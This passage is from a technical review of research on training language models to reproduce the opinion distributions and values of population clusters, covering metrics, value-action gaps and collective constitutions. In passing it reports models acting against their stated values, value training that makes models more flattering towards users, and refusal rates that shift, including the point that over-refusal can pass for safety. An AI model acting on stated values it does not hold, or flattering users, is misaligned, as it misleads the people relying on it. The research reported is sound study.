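| Middle-income countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Middle-income countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

On new questions, this model did as well for countries it had never trained on as for countries in its training data. Its scores were about 0.10 lower on new questions than on familiar ones. Cao and colleagues write that new questions were harder for all the models, but in their table this is clear only for the four Llama and Vicuna models. The three distilled Qwen models scored about as well on both kinds of question.

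Averaged over the five tests, naming the wrong country lowered the seven trained models' scores by only 0.015 to 0.037. (The paper's text gives an average drop of 16.7%, which doesn't match the table.) So between about half and nine tenths of the improvement from training remained. The models had mainly learned how people anywhere tend to answer such questions, and how to express that as probabilities for the answer letters.

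How much the training seems to help also depends on the prompt used for the untrained model. The untrained scores come from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, a method that works badly for chat models. When Cao and colleagues instead asked the same untrained Llama model to state the percentages, its average score rose from 0.613 to 0.738, compared with 0.823 after training. On new questions, the trained model scored only 0.03 to 0.04 higher than the untrained model prompted this way.

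Their version of the population baseline seems faulty. For familiar questions, it uses the average answer distribution of the training countries, which scored just 0.509 on the African countries. The trained model scored 0.826 even when answering for a random country. The average of many countries is normally closer to a given country than one random country is, so a correct calculation would probably have given a much stronger baseline, perhaps one that the trained models struggle to beat.

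Cao and colleagues also found that answers differed more between real countries than between the models' predictions for them, with or without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the base Llama model's answers slightly more varied across countries. The chat version's answers were more varied to begin with, and fine-tuning made them less so, leaving the two models with nearly the same variation. Variation across countries wasn't consistently related to accuracy. Developers who work with clusters should likewise expect the predicted answers to differ too little between clusters.

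The training also improved results on a different survey, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. The chat model's score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten training countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 for the middle-income ones. Cao and colleagues still advise against using language models to simulate survey distributions for now, because even their best models made systematic errors.

### New topics and side effects

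A question on a new topic is a harder test than a new question on a familiar topic. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tried both tests on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, using questions from Pew's panel. The inputs named no group, so the target was always the distribution of answers among Americans in general.

After training on a random 70% of the OpinionQA questions, the model's average Wasserstein distance from the human answers on new questions was 0.13, compared with 0.22 before training. Jo also included a baseline that most studies lack, in which the untrained model uses a single temperature for all questions, chosen to bring it as close as possible to the human answers. Changing the temperature makes the model more or less certain without teaching it anything about opinions, but it still cut the distance to 0.17, which is more than half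 of the improvement from training. Choosing the best temperature separately for each question gave 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers.

Jo then trained a model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. The eight topics included religion, gender, politics and the COVID-19 pandemic. Training on almost any topic brought the model's answers closer to people's answers on almost every other topic. The largest improvements were on trust in institutions after training on the pandemic or politics, and on everyday uses of technology after training on technology companies. Jo infers that training carries over best between topics on which people's opinions are related.

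That may explain which improvements were largest, but a simpler explanation for the improvement nearly everywhere is that an overconfident model gets closer to the human answers on any subject when it learns to spread its probabilities more evenly. Applying the single-temperature baseline to each pair of topics would separate the two effects, but Jo reports that baseline only for the random split.

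Jo also checked which other abilities the training had damaged. After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on most subjects of a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, possibly because it had learned to spread its probability over the answer letters even when only one answer is correct. A second model, trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on the same test but lost some of its ability to write. About a third of its short stories broke off early, and its jokes lacked punchlines. A survey test would not reveal either model's problems, so developers should also test on some unrelated tasks.

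### What each measure misses

In the earlier example, 45% of a cluster said religion was very important, 30% rather important, 15% not very important and 10% not at all important. The table shows how four imaginary models score against that cluster. Accuracy is the chance that the model's answer matches that of a random member, and squared error is the squared difference between the model's average answer and the cluster's.

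| Model's answers | Accuracy | Squared error | Wasserstein distance | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster's own shares | 32.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always "very important" | 45% | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "Very important" 10% of the time, otherwise "rather important" | 31.5% | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The cluster's shares in reverse order | 18% | 1.44 | 1.2 | 1 |

The model with the highest accuracy ignores 55% of the members. A model with zero squared error never gives either of the two less religious answers, and one with a perfect spread ratio reverses the cluster's opinions. On real data, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found only a weak correlation between mean squared distance and KL divergence, so the choice between them can change which model looks best.

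Wasserstein distance ranks these four models sensibly, but it only works for answers that have an order. For a question about which party people support, developers can use total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. The two measures can disagree even when the answers are ordered. Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models beat uniform guessing in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 on total variation. The models often put their probability near the right answers without matching the share of people who gave each answer.

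A model can also have a low average distance even if it fails to tell clusters apart. If every cluster's answers are close to the population's, a model that gives every cluster the population's answers will score well. Grief-Albert and colleagues therefore tested whether the groups that differed most in the survey also differed most in the models. The rank correlation was 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for the assistant versions.

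An average over groups can hide which groups a model represents badly. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, training a Polish model on the five demographic groups it represented worst reduced misalignment by 16.8%. Before the training, the worst-represented groups were American; afterwards, they were older Chinese people. Developers should report the error for every cluster, not only the average.

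### Links between answers

None of these measures reflects how one person's answers relate to each other. Suppose the same half of a cluster attends religious services and opposes divorce. A model that gets both shares right but treats the questions as unrelated would score perfectly on every measure in the table above, but a quarter of the population it produces would attend services and accept divorce, which no real member does.

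Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested for such links with 193 WVS questions and ten groups, including Germans, women, conservatives and older people. They compared two ways of making Phi-3, a small model, answer for a group. One used a prompt, and the other used OpinionGPT, a set of adapters for the same model. Each adapter was trained on posts from a Reddit forum, such as one where people ask Germans questions. Each version answered every question 500 times.

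For eight of the ten groups, the adapters matched people's answers to individual questions better than prompting did. Prompting made the answers less varied than the unprompted model's, while the adapters made them more varied, often more varied than people's answers.

The researchers then computed each group's average answer to each question. For every pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between these averages across the ten groups. For example, if groups that value religion more also accept divorce less, the two questions have a negative correlation. They then scored how well the pattern of correlations in the models matched the human one. A perfect match scores 1, and shuffled data scores about 0.

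| Level | Prompting | Adapters | Two halves of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of questions | 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.999 |
| Pairs of topics | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.997 |

The adapters had a clear advantage on single questions but not on pairs of questions, and both methods were far from the human level. So a better match on each question doesn't guarantee a better match on how the questions are related. The study is a limited comparison of prompting with fine-tuning on surveys because the adapters learned from Reddit posts, not survey answers. Each correlation was also calculated from only ten averages.

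Averages across groups can't show whether individuals are realistic. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, proved that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group doesn't change the score. In their WVS data, simulated people whose answers to different questions were unrelated scored 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 for two halves of the human sample.

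They proposed a measure that compares whole people, each represented by their answers to 100 questions. Each real person is matched with the most similar simulated one, and the distance between them is recorded. The score is the 95th percentile of these distances divided by the 95th percentile of the distances between real people and their nearest real neighbours. A score of 1 means the simulated people cover the population as well as another human sample would. The table shows results for Americans in the WVS and in the American National Election Studies (ANES).

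| Simulated people | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Correct shares and correlations between questions | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Latent class analysis with two classes | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Six prompted models, after correcting the shares | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |
| Correct shares, unrelated answers | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six prompted models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |

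All six language models did worse than a baseline that drew each answer independently, using the share of people who gave it. After their shares were corrected question by question, the models did slightly better than that baseline, so their answers contained some realistic links to each other, but fewer than those of a latent class model with only two classes. The statistical baselines had an advantage because they learned from the same people used for the test. Larger models, more reasoning and longer histories of earlier answers helped in some cases, but no setting matched the baseline with correct correlations.

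Llama 3.3 70B produced simulated people who were too typical, while GPT-5.4 nano, on the ANES questions, produced many who were unlike any real respondent.

Kumagae and Kaneko tested only prompted models, so a model fine-tuned on clusters might do better. To find out, a developer would have the model answer the whole questionnaire as one person, with that person's earlier answers in the input. Most studies ask each question separately, so a simulated person's answers can't be related beyond what the group description implies.

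### Option order, wording and written answers

The way a developer asks the questions can distort all of these results. Models tend to favour certain letters or positions in a list, regardless of the options' content. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the options, their trained Llama model's average score fell from 0.823 to 0.782. They consider this drop small compared with the effect of training, but naming the wrong country lowered the score by about as much, to 0.786. The model had probably learned, in part, where the popular answers usually appear.

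Developers can average the results over several orders of the answer options. For scales such as "very important" to "not at all important", it makes sense to use only the normal order and its reverse, because no survey designer would scramble the options. Training on both orders should also make the model rely less on an option's position.

Researchers also have to choose how to read the model's answers. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three methods on 206 World Values Survey questions: the probability of each option's letter, the probability of the full answer, and the text that the model writes. They varied the instructions, reversed the letters and replaced them with other labels. Results from all three methods changed considerably, though less in larger models. The probability of the full answer was the most stable. Written answers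 weren't consistently more stable than letter probabilities when the instructions changed.

Many models treat the letter A and the letter A after a space as different tokens, the units of text to which they assign probabilities. In some cases, switching between them changed the most likely answer to more than half of the questions. Shen and colleagues counted both tokens.

Written answers avoid the problem of letters, but another model then has to match each reply to an option. The one that Grief-Albert and colleagues used agreed only partly with a human expert (a kappa of 0.66), so it added errors. Sampling also adds error, because an answer that a model gives 10% of the time will be missing from ten samples in 35% of cases. Libovický found that results also depend on whether models reason before answering, and recommends letting them reason and taking dozens of samples. An adapter trained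 to answer with a single letter should also be tested in that format.

The probabilities a model gives to answer letters and the answers it writes can respond differently to the same change. When Shen and colleagues told models which country to answer for, the letter probabilities usually moved closer to that country's survey results than the written answers did. In some models, including Llama 3.1 70B, the written answers hardly changed. A test based on letter probabilities may therefore exaggerate the difference users would notice.

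Fine-tuning on letters could widen this gap. Jo asked the model trained on OpinionQA eight questions, including what it thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 replies to each. Training had brought the model's letter probabilities much closer to Americans' answers, but Jo could see no difference between its replies and those of the original model.

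## Testing whether the values carry over to judgments and actions

A model can match its cluster on every survey question and still give users the same advice as before fine-tuning, as the replies of Jo's model suggest. Training on survey answers rewards a model for producing the right letter or number after text that looks like a survey question. The model can do this by learning a narrow rule, such as writing a 5 after any statement about safety, but that rule has no bearing on a user's question about pensions.

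Questionnaire items make such rules easy to learn, because the value they measure is usually obvious. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that the value an item measures explains more of the score a model gives it after instruction training than before. The effect was smaller for items reworded to hide the value, and answers to the reworded items agreed better with the models' responses to everyday scenarios.

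Developers can test a value in steps, each further from the questionnaire than the last. The examples in the table are for a cluster that puts security first.

| Test | Example | What a pass adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded item | How well does "I check the locks twice before bed" describe you? | The model recognises the value in new words |
| Advice | Should I leave a permanent job for a start-up? | The value affects what the model writes freely |
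| Moral judgment | Was I wrong to refuse my friend a large loan? | The value affects how it judges people's conduct |
| Choice in a task | Booking a trip, with or without a refundable ticket | The value affects what it does when nobody mentions values |

A model that passes only the first test may still be useful for simulating surveys, but an assistant has to pass the others. Kang and colleagues ran early versions of two of these tests, one on free writing and one on everyday behaviour.

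### Stated values and chosen actions

Even without survey training, models sometimes choose actions that contradict the values they state. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models how far they agreed with 56 values in 132 settings, such as health care in Nigeria. The models then chose between two actions, one consistent with the value and one against it. Their choices contradicted their stated views in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model.

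The study's main score, F1, makes the gap look much larger because it ignores every case in which a model endorsed a value and then acted on it, and those were the majority. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.18 and the best model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.56, where 1 is perfect. The direction of the mismatches is more informative. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then acted on it 1,385 times, and did the reverse only 36 times. In most of Claude Sonnet 4's mismatches, it endorsed a value and then chose the action against it. A questionnaire would therefore understate how often GPT-3.5-turbo acts on these values and overstate how often Claude Sonnet 4 does. Some mismatches may also come from doubtful labels. For example, delegating tasks and keeping a team to its deadlines counted as acting on social power, but a manager who dislikes power would do both.

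*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values models stated with the dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios, and found a gap that persisted when the models reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning. Developers should therefore test a model's final output or actions, even if its reasoning mentions the right values.

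People's choices don't always match their stated values either. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave 47 Americans the 40-item PVQ and then more than 100 dilemmas from Reddit, each with four actions that expressed different Schwartz values. The participants' value profiles from the questionnaire and from their choices correlated at only 0.41, compared with 0.32 for ten language models. Part of the mismatch in people is noise, since participants gave the same answer to a repeated dilemma only 69% of the time.

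*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) used a stricter test, with five pairs of questions that posed the same trade-off in two forms. Participants took the same side both times in only 33% of pairs. When a model predicted their answers from full interviews, the predicted answers took the same side in 48% of pairs, so a simulated respondent can be more consistent than a real one. Averaging over a cluster's members cancels some of this noise, but a developer shouldn't expect the cluster's choices to match its values perfectly.

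The dilemmas also show why a model trained on one cluster needs to be compared with a model trained on another. All ten models in Huang, Qin and colleagues' study chose values in nearly the same proportions, with correlations of at least 0.99, and so did the average person. This is probably because the actions written for some values were better advice. If so, a model's choices alone would reveal little about its values, but a difference between models trained on different clusters would still be meaningful.

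### Changing one value and judging disputes

Nie and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training on survey ratings changes a model's judgments. They used a language model to write 594 statements, each expressing one of the ten Schwartz values, and combined them with differently worded questions to make 16,000 examples. Each model first rated every statement from 1 to 6. Then, for each value, the researchers changed the ratings of its statements to 1, kept the model's own ratings for the other nine values, and trained an adapter on the result. They also trained a control adapter on the same examples with all ratings unchanged, so practice with the format can't explain a difference between the adapters.

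On statements kept out of training, ratings of the chosen value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on average in the three models. Ratings of the other values changed by 0.18 to 0.56 points.

The researchers then used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and predicted the verdicts of people who care a lot about that value and people who care little. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. People who value security highly are expected to side with the poster, and others with the friend. Two annotators checked 290 posts and found the labels mostly reasonable.

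The models could find the poster in the wrong, find the poster in the right, or stay neutral. The score for each post was

$$\Delta p_{\text{low}} - \Delta p_{\text{high}} + 0.5\,\Delta p_{\text{other}},$$

where each $\Delta p$ is the difference in a verdict's probability between the trained model and the control. "Low" and "high" mark the verdicts expected from people who care little or much about the value, and "other" is the remaining verdict. The table gives the average scores in percent.

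| Value lowered | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.51 | 25.62 | 8.72 |
| Achievement | 95 | 13.66 | 19.21 | 39.58 |
| Power | 243 | −0.87 | 7.43 | 5.35 |
| Security | 500 | 10.64 | 12.35 | 60.66 |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.58 | −2.39 | −3.04 |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.48 | 9.04 | 13.98 |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.62 | 8.17 | 14.55 |
| Weighted average | 2,838 | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |

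If 10 percentage points of probability move from the "high" verdict to the "low" one, the score rises by 20, so the averages correspond to direct shifts of about 2.5, 5 and 9 points. The averages don't measure the share of verdicts that changed. Qwen's lead depends on including security. Without it, Qwen averages 9.5 and Llama 10.2.

Conformity is the clearest case of training changing survey answers without changing judgments as intended. Training lowered conformity ratings by 1.9 to 3.1 points, but the verdicts moved slightly the wrong way in all three models. The cause seems to be the wording of the conformity statements, about three quarters of which contained words of restraint such as "follow", "obey" or "respect". When GPT-4o rewrote them to describe things a person actively does, the scores became positive, at 2.03 to 3.55. Rewriting the universalism statements to describe restraint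 cut Qwen's score from 14.55 to −11.76. Some PVQ items also describe restraint, such as never breaking rules, so a developer who copies them into training examples may get little change in behaviour.

Some of the shift may be unrelated to the chosen value. Training to lower hedonism reduced its survey ratings by only 0.00 to 0.58 points, but the verdicts still shifted by 8% to 18%. Only 20 posts involved hedonism, so this is weak evidence. Still, training a model to give any value a rating of 1 might make its verdicts generally harsher or more lenient. Testing each value's adapter on posts about every other value, such as the security adapter on posts about benevolence, would settle this, but Nie and colleagues don't report such a test.

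Two alternatives did worse. Preference training on pairs of opposing statements averaged between −3.59 and 1.13 across the three models. Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal numbers while it runs, averaged between −0.75 and 1.18.

The study shows that training on a few hundred rated statements can change judgments the training never mentions. It doesn't show that a cluster's values would carry over in the same way, because the researchers chose the ratings rather than collecting them from people. A real cluster differs from the average on several values at once, usually by much less than 2.5 points. If the effect shrinks in proportion, a one-point difference in one value would shift verdicts by only about 1 to 4 percentage points. Many clusters also rate some values above the average, and raising a value to 6 had much weaker effects, of 0.61% to 3.61%, partly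 because the models already rated most values highly. A direct test would be to train one adapter on a cluster's actual ratings and another on the population's, then compare their verdicts.

### Choices in a task

Nie and colleagues also had the models play text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, where players are instructed to complete goals and collect points. Lowering achievement reduced the game score in all three models, by 3.08 to 9.55 points. Lowering power had mixed effects, and in Llama it increased measured power-seeking.

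In Llama and Falcon, lowering power also reduced the game score, by more than half as much as lowering achievement did, so the effect is not limited to achievement. Lowering one value may have weakened the other, because they are neighbours on the Schwartz circle. The training may also have made the models worse at the game.

A model's strong default choice can also hide a group's characteristics. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) gave the model GLM-5.2 descriptions based on Turkish WVS respondents and had it choose a flight from Istanbul to Berlin for each. It chose the cheapest flight in 80% of 60 runs. It paid for comfort in 7% of runs for middle-income people and 32% for high-income people, so the description had some influence. However, income is not a value, and Özkan prompted the model instead of training it.

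Another of Özkan's tests shows how a faulty task can make a model look indifferent. GLM-5.2 bought in-flight meals no more often on long flights than on short ones, but the long flight cost ten times as much and used up most of the budget. With affordability held constant, GLM-5.2 bought meals 10 percentage points more often on long flights, and two other models bought them 35 and 42 points more often. To test a cluster's values, a developer should likewise hold affordability constant and vary only the feature relevant to the value, such as whether a ticket is refundable.

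### Advice when values conflict

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested written advice using real people's values. They generated 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, the organiser of a seaside festival wants an exciting night-time water-sports show, but it could harm seagrass and nesting birds. The value profiles came from 959 Americans who had answered a 57-item PVQ covering 19 narrower values. From these, they chose 152 profiles that differed from one another as much as possible.

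Their system gives the model only the values that matter for the question. A classifier rates each value's relevance $r_v$ as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies this by the person's centred score $u_v$:

$$s_v = u_v \, r_v.$$

Suppose someone scores 1.2 on protecting nature, 0.8 on dependability and −0.9 on stimulation, and the festival's relevance ratings for these values are 1, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each score by its rating gives 1.2, 0.4 and −0.9. The prompt then instructs the model to favour nature and dependability, the two highest, and to give stimulation a low priority.

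Poole and Jahanbakhsh also trained a Llama 3.1 8B adapter for each of the 19 values, using preference training on about 137 pairs of advice per value. Another language model rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values. The table gives the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's own priorities, along with a rating of the reply's logic from 1 to 5.

| Method | Correlation | Logic |
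|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Steering and selected values | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Adapters and selected values | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographics made almost no difference. Selecting the relevant values worked better than listing all of them. Adapters alone did no better than that simple prompt, but combining adapters with the prompt worked best.

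Preference training worked here but failed in Nie and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the training pairs here were full pieces of advice, like the replies in the test, whereas Nie and colleagues trained on short statements and tested on verdicts. Preference training may still need to be combined with a prompt. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used it to give models one of 15 traits, such as honesty or curiosity, and had them write about political issues. In three instruction-trained models, the trait appeared in about 3% of texts before training and 4% afterwards. With a prompt alone, it appeared in 16% to 54% of texts, and with both training and a prompt, in 22% to 56%.

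The results also varied across people. With the best method, the correlation was 0.61 for people who put protecting nature first but 0.41 for those who put power over others first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's general training favours caring, cautious advice. Clusters that rank power or achievement highly may therefore get a less faithful model than other clusters.

Human readers noticed less of a change than the table suggests. In a separate study, 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed particular values on a six-point scale. Selecting values in the prompt raised the average rating of the intended values from only 4.44 to 4.62, although it nearly tripled the correlation in the table. The readers didn't rate the adapters' replies for values. The system looks up a person's profile for every question, so the study tests how well a model follows values it receives,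 not whether training gave it those values. A developer could use a cluster mean in place of the individual profile.

### Side effects

Training on one cluster's answers can change values that the developer didn't intend to change. According to the Schwartz circle, when a model's security score falls, its conformity and tradition scores should also fall slightly, and its self-direction and stimulation scores should rise. Nie and colleagues report an average of absolute changes, which can't distinguish this pattern from random drift. For example, when they lowered security in Llama, the other nine values moved by 0.89 points on average, though the training examples kept those values fixed. Developers should record the direction of each change and compare all ten values with the cluster's profile. A fall in a value next to security on the circle, such as conformity, is an error only if the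 cluster rates that value highly.

Nie and colleagues' adapters lost little general ability, scoring 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.2 to 2.0 points lower on school mathematics. The quality of advice needs a separate check, preferably by people. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, a language model rated the logic of the best-aligned replies 0.56 points lower than that of ordinary ones, but human readers rated it only 0.22 points lower.

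Safety is harder to predict from a value's name. Arora and colleagues gave their models harmful requests and counted refusals. Training for empathy, honesty or respect for the law increased refusals. Training for violence or deception reduced them, and training for creativity reduced them more than either. Training for any of the 15 traits also made the models more validating towards users, which could encourage flattery. Choi and colleagues had already found that models produced more toxic text after training on Schwartz profiles. Every cluster's adapter therefore needs a safety test, even if the cluster's values sound harmless. The test should include some harmless requests, since a model that refuses too much can appear safe.

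### Asking members of the cluster

In these studies, language models or outside annotators determined what a value implies. GPT-4o, for instance, labelled refusing the loan as what people who value security would do. Some of these people might think that friends who help one another are the best security, but only they can confirm that. If the developer, the labelling model and the trained model all reflect the same stereotype of a cluster, the trained model can pass every automatic test even if the stereotype is wrong.

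Poole and Jahanbakhsh object that people who judge whether a reply reflects their values may be influenced by other qualities, such as how well it is written. A suitable comparison can separate these influences.

Survey files are anonymous, so the developer has to recruit new people, assign them to clusters based on their answers to the value questions, and leave out anyone almost equally close to two clusters. If a cluster contains 5% of the population, finding 100 members means screening about 2,000 people. The members should first answer a dozen dilemmas themselves, including a few repeats. Their answers show what the cluster would choose, and the repeats show how much consistency can reasonably be expected of a model.

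Each participant then sees pairs of replies to new dilemmas, one from the model for cluster A and one from the model for a contrasting cluster B. Both models should have the same base model and training method, and the replies should be about equally long and in random order. Participants choose the reply closer to the advice they would want, and say separately which is better written. The result that matters is

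$$P(\text{A's reply} \mid \text{member of A}) - P(\text{A's reply} \mid \text{member of B}).$$

Suppose that members of cluster A choose the reply from A's model 64% of the time and members of cluster B choose it 52% of the time. Even B's members slightly prefer it, so A's model may write somewhat better, but writing quality alone would affect both groups about equally. The 12-point difference between the groups suggests that the models differ in a way that matches the clusters' values. A difference of zero would mean that the training had produced nothing that members recognise as their own.

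If 100 members of each cluster judged 12 pairs each and every judgment were independent, the difference would have a typical sampling error of about 2 percentage points. The true error is larger because each person judges several pairs and many people judge the same ones, so the developer should estimate it by resampling both people and dilemmas. The cost is modest. Huang, Qin and colleagues paid $20 for a session of about two hours, and their study of 55 people cost about $1,300, though eight participants failed the attention checks.

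Evaluators should ask participants who reject their own cluster's reply to explain why. The reply may misrepresent what the value means to them, or it may express the right value too bluntly, and each problem would require a different change to the training data.

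## Building one assistant from several clusters

A developer who has trained and tested a model for each cluster may still have to offer everyone a single assistant. That assistant needs default rules, and people in different clusters may want different ones.

### Four ways to combine clusters

Suppose a country has two clusters. The cautious cluster, with 60% of the population, puts security first, and the independent cluster, with 40%, puts self-direction first. The developer asks members of both about two rules. Under the job rule, the assistant advises users not to leave a secure job until they have another. In the cautious cluster 90% agree with this rule, compared with only 20% in the independent cluster. Under the uncertainty rule, the assistant tells users when it isn't sure of a fact. In the cautious cluster 95% agree with this rule, as do 90% in the independent cluster.

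Across the population, $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 62\%$ support the job rule and 93% support the uncertainty rule. The table shows what each method produces, assuming that people who reject the job rule want the assistant not to follow it.

| Method | Job rule | Uncertainty rule | People who get what they want on the job rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by population, majority decides | Applies to everyone | Applies to everyone | 62% |
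| Weight by population, answer in proportion | Applies in 62% of conversations | Applies in 93% of conversations | 53% |
| Route each user to a cluster | Applies to the cautious cluster | Applies to everyone | 86% |
| Present several views | The assistant gives the case for staying and the case for leaving | Little to present, since nearly everyone agrees | Each side hears its own argument |
| Train on what the clusters share | No rule | Applies to everyone | Depends on the model's earlier training |

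Answering in proportion to cluster size works for simulating a survey, but an assistant that does this can give two people opposite advice on the same question by chance. Letting the majority decide avoids this but leaves out most of the independent cluster.

Routing, which could use a separate adapter for each cluster, does best here if the developer assigns users to the right clusters. If a share $e$ of each cluster's users are assigned to the wrong one, the 86% falls to $0.86 - 0.72e$, so routing is worse than the majority's rule once more than a third of users are misplaced. Developers also can't use routing to settle rules that protect other people. For example, whether an assistant should help a user read a partner's private messages shouldn't depend on the user's cluster.

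An assistant can present several views when it gives advice, but not when it acts. If a user asks for a resignation letter, the assistant either adds a warning or doesn't. Training only on rules the clusters share may not be neutral, because it leaves that choice to whatever the model learned before, which may favour one cluster.

Some developers may want to give each cluster equal weight, so that a large one can't always outvote a small one. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the result then depends on how the groups are divided. With equal weights, support for the job rule is 55%, the average of 90% and 20%. If the algorithm splits the independent cluster into two with the same views, support falls to 43% and the rule fails.

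### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-known attempt to train a model on what groups share began in 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which seeks ways to give the public a say in AI. They built on Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles called a constitution. A language model then picks whichever of two responses better fits a principle, and its choices serve as training data.

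*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the public wrote such a list. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Participants used a version of Polis, a program for large online discussions, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training couldn't fulfil, which left 275 statements.

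Polis then formed opinion groups from the votes. It placed each participant on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divided the map with k-means. This produced two groups. (The published figure gives them 708 and 386 members, which adds up to more than the 1,002 participants.) For each statement, the researchers multiplied the groups' rates of agreement to get its "group-aware consensus":

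$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

In the example above, the job rule scores $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ and the uncertainty rule scores $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.86$. Huang, Liao and colleagues added statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agree with it.

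That cutoff makes sense only for two groups, because every additional group lowers the product. A statement with 90% support in each of four groups scores 0.66 and fails. With 100 clusters, as in Kang and colleagues' work, a statement with 99% support in every cluster would score only 0.37. A developer with many clusters could instead use the lowest agreement rate among them, though small clusters would make that figure noisy.

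*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The product partly answers this objection, because either group can block a statement that the other likes. But it protects only minorities large enough to form a group. If 5% of the population, all in the smaller group, rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score about 0.86.

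The team merged similar statements by hand and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

Huang, Liao and colleagues then trained two models, Public and Standard, that differed only in their constitution. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but rated the Standard model slightly more harmless. The gap in harmlessness was only just statistically significant, at 22 Elo points, which means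 the Standard model would win about 53% of comparisons.

The Public model also represented Americans' opinions less well, scoring 2 to 3 percentage points lower on OpinionQA for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang, Liao and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give a political opinion, in line with the public's demand for impartiality. So people may want an assistant that doesn't answer as they would, and a developer who trains on their survey answers would miss this.

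The study didn't measure how well either model followed its constitution, or settle what a model should do when two principles conflict. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, notes that nobody had investigated how closely such models follow particular principles.

OpenAI has since tried a different form of public input. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left their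 disagreements for later work, which might produce several sets of defaults for people with different values. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in this kind of public feedback.

Anthropic published a new, 79-page constitution in January 2026. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) notes that the document never mentions the 2023 experiment and concludes that the company ignored its own evidence. The omission doesn't prove this, because Anthropic could have used some of the public's ideas without saying so. But according to Abiri, the company alone decided what the text would contain.

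### The moral graph

Statements that everyone accepts are often vague. One of the public's principles is "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use this example to argue against selecting what groups have in common. They also reject averaging and voting, because people need different values in different situations and can learn better ones. They propose instead asking people which values are wiser.

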